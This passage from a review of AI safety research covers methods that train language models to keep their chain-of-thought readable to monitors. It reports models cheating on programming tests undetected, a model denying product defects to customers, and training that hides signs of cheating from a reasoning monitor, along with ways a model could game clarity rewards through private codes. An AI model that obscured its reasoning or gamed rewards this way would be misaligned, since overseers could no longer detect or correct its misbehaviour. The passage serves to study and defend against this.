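*Sufficiency* measures whether the trace gives another reader enough to work out the answer. A program removes the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o-mini guesses the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two guesses match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing, and the two guesses can match even if both are wrong.

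Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for correct answers only. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the puzzles where both ended up very low, models trained to answer without reasoning scored about 5 points higher on average. The model didn't need its reasoning traces to solve those puzzles, so the reward depended little on what the traces contained.

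This complicates the finding by Xiong and colleagues that outcome-based training can make reasoning easier to monitor. They also found that training on excessively hard tasks produced negligible gains in monitorability, and that allowing longer traces during training could reduce those gains even when it improved performance.

A few good examples before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Yu and colleagues took eight kinds of puzzle with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on explanations by o3-mini, without the final answers. The approximate scores after reinforcement learning were:

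| Examples used | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. These may have taught the model how to solve the puzzles as well as how to write about them, so the higher accuracy can't all be credited to clearer reasoning.

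Yu and colleagues also added one of the two scores to the reward for a correct answer:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha \cdot \text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta \cdot \text{CIR}$$

SR is the sufficiency score. A weight of 1 worked best for both. Rewarding either property generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. In one comparison, the model trained with only the answer reward was slightly more accurate, but further experiments suggested that this difference wasn't robust.

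A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question as well as the answer, and found that sufficiency had still improved. The extra rewards didn't reliably help with puzzles the model could almost never solve, because the rewards contain no information about how to solve a puzzle.

### Reasoning that predicts the output

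A monitor often needs to know what a model is about to do, whether or not the task has a correct answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express this with *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a prompt X, a trace Z and an output O, it is

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(O \mid X, Z)}{\pi(O \mid X)} \right]$$

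If a prompt leaves four outputs equally likely, a trace that always reveals which one will follow carries 2 bits of information about the output. A trace that only rules out two of them carries 1 bit, and one that leaves the odds unchanged carries none.

Reading a trace can't help a monitor if the trace reveals nothing about the output. But a trace in a private code could contain all the information and still be useless to an outsider. Anwar and colleagues call it an *information gap* when a monitor can't interpret the trace, and an *elicitation error* when it misjudges the output despite being able to tell what the output will be. A phrase like "vantage illusions parted" could cause an information gap. When three model judges accepted the false security analysis, their mistake was closer to an elicitation error, since the analysis was clearly worded.

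In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), they turned mutual information into a separate stage of training, with no reward for correct answers and no monitor. The model writes n traces and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for attempt i compares the probability of its output after its own trace with the average probability of that output after all the traces:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|} \left[ \log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k) \right]$$

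Dividing by the output's length stops the model from raising its reward just by writing longer outputs. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and one output has a probability of 90% after its own trace and 10% after each of the other seven. The average is 20%, so the part in brackets is ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. If the output is equally likely after every trace, the reward is zero, however clearly the model wrote. Traces in the most informative quarter earn no extra reward for being even more informative, so that training concentrates on the rest.

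The model could also earn this reward by inventing a code, because the probabilities come from the model itself. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the output that follows a given trace can move from what the starting model would have written after that trace. They measure the distance with the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than the KL divergence does:

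$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x \frac{(P(x) - Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}$$

The model can change which traces it writes, but training penalizes it for changing what a trace leads to. This penalty helps preserve the meanings that words have when the stage begins. If earlier training has already taught the model to read "dog" as "grooming", the penalty will help preserve that meaning too.

### Repairing damaged reasoning

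Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. The first was a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to shorten its reasoning. They graded its reasoning traces from 0 to 4 by combining legibility and coverage, as Emmons and colleagues define them. Shortening had lowered the average grade on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

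The exact size of the recovery is uncertain. The repaired model's score on the science questions is 3.465 in an appendix, slightly below the damaged model's 3.480 in the main text, so the two figures probably come from different rounds of grading. Accuracy on the mathematics problems had fallen from 78% to 59%, and the new training raised it only to 64%.

The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to cheat on programming tests while a monitor that read only its reasoning found little wrong. The table shows the effect of the new training with and without the χ² limit.

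| | Damaged model | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. The result also depended on the choice of limit. When Anwar and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.5, false alarms rose to 14.9% and the share of correct programs fell to 30.4%, with large differences between runs.

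Another test supports the idea that the limit preserved meanings. Anwar and colleagues gave the repaired model's traces to the damaged model and had it write the programs. The damaged model got 47.6% right, almost as many as the repaired model's 48.2%. So the repaired model improved because it wrote different reasoning, which the damaged model could already use, and not because it read reasoning in a new way.

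The third model originally denied product defects to customers less than 1% of the time. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents taught it to deny them in 55.6% of the relevant cases, and the new training cut that to 24.5%. A monitor reading the reasoning caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% before the new training.

The method also helped undamaged models. On three safety benchmarks, a monitor reading the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model became 5 to 11 percentage points better at predicting whether the response would be safe. But the reasoning tended to get longer. On science questions, GPT-OSS-120B's average trace grew from 71 to 115 sentences under the looser of two limits. The share of traces with at least one step that clearly affected the answer rose only from 42% to 45%, well within the margin of error.

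In the programming and customer-service tests, the training changed what the models did as well as what they wrote. Less cheating is welcome, but a developer who used this training before investigating a model might remove some of the behaviour the investigation was meant to find.

### When training makes reasoning look innocent

Developers who train reasoning badly can lose a good way to catch cheating. In tests by Baker and colleagues, a monitor caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating with access to the model's reasoning, compared with 60% without it. They then trained a less advanced model with a reward that depended partly on a monitor's verdict on its reasoning. With a little of this training, the model became more capable without cheating more. With too much, its reasoning no longer looked suspicious to the monitor, but the model still cheated at a significant rate.

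Such a reward favours reasoning that contains no sign of misbehaviour. The model can earn it by behaving well or by leaving out the signs, and if cheating also earns a reward, cheating and leaving out the signs may earn more than behaving well. The developer sees fewer alarms in either case.

Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to avoid strong optimization pressure on a model's reasoning, even if that makes the model slightly weaker or more expensive. They call this drawback a *monitorability tax*. It differs from the legibility tax, which is the accuracy lost by training a model to be clear. They also warn that developers who fix only the flawed tasks a monitor finds may gradually favour kinds of cheating it can't find, though the researchers had seen no evidence of this.

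Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully solve the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that training on outputs alone can make reasoning less revealing in two ways. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training that rewards the output also reinforces the reasoning.

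Blocking the first route requires teaching the model that the rules for its output don't apply to its reasoning. Blocking the second requires keeping the reward for a safe-looking output from reinforcing the reasoning that came before it. The paper introduces two mitigations and reports that they give a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

Imitation can have side effects too, if Schoen is right that safety fine-tuning increased o3's repetitive loops. But the puzzle experiments show that examples can make reasoning much clearer, so the effect depends largely on what the examples contain.

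### Can a reward favour clarity but not innocence?

The methods differ most in who has to understand the text:

| Method | What earns the reward | Reader during training | Main cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | A correct solution that convinces the verifier | A much smaller model | Half the gain in accuracy | A GPT-4 model on school arithmetic |
| Separate translator | A convincing solution with the solver's answer | A smaller model | A second model to train and run | 7 billion parameters, school arithmetic |
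| Causal importance | An answer that depends on the whole trace | The model itself | Extra computation | 3 billion parameters, puzzles |
| Sufficiency | A trace that makes sense without the question | GPT-4o-mini | Extra computation | 3 billion parameters, puzzles |
| Mutual information | A trace that predicts its own output | The model itself | Longer reasoning, changed behaviour | 120 billion parameters, science questions and customer service |

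None of these tests involved a leading model during its full commercial training. Only Kirchner and colleagues had people try to use the text, and the solutions they tested were written for a reader. The evidence that private reasoning became easier to follow comes from other models, not from people.

In principle, it is easy to reward reasoning for being clear without rewarding it for looking innocent. Suppose one trace says "I'll fix the function" and another says "I'll skip the tests", and each model then does what it wrote. The mutual-information reward doesn't favour either trace, since both predict what follows. A monitor that penalizes bad intentions would favour the first trace, even if the model that wrote it then skipped the tests.

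A clear trace can still leave out the real reason for an answer. If the professor's note makes a model choose C whatever reasoning it writes, a tidy derivation of C can earn the full reward for sufficiency. Rewarding sufficiency alone would therefore be risky. The same derivation should earn almost no reward for causal importance or mutual information, because the answer doesn't depend on the trace.

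A developer who rewards clear reasoning may also train the model against every case of cheating that a monitor catches. If clearer reasoning makes cheating easier to catch, this combination gives the model a reason to be vague. The developer could avoid this direct pressure by using the monitor only to block actions or alert people.

Anwar and colleagues' earlier experiments suggest that a clarity reward can also counteract pressure to evade a monitor. The researchers rewarded models for completing tasks and satisfying a monitor, and found that adding a reward for mutual information kept the reasoning revealing and reduced cheating. The models were small, and the environments were built for the experiments. In the later paper, they leave open whether the improvement would survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor.
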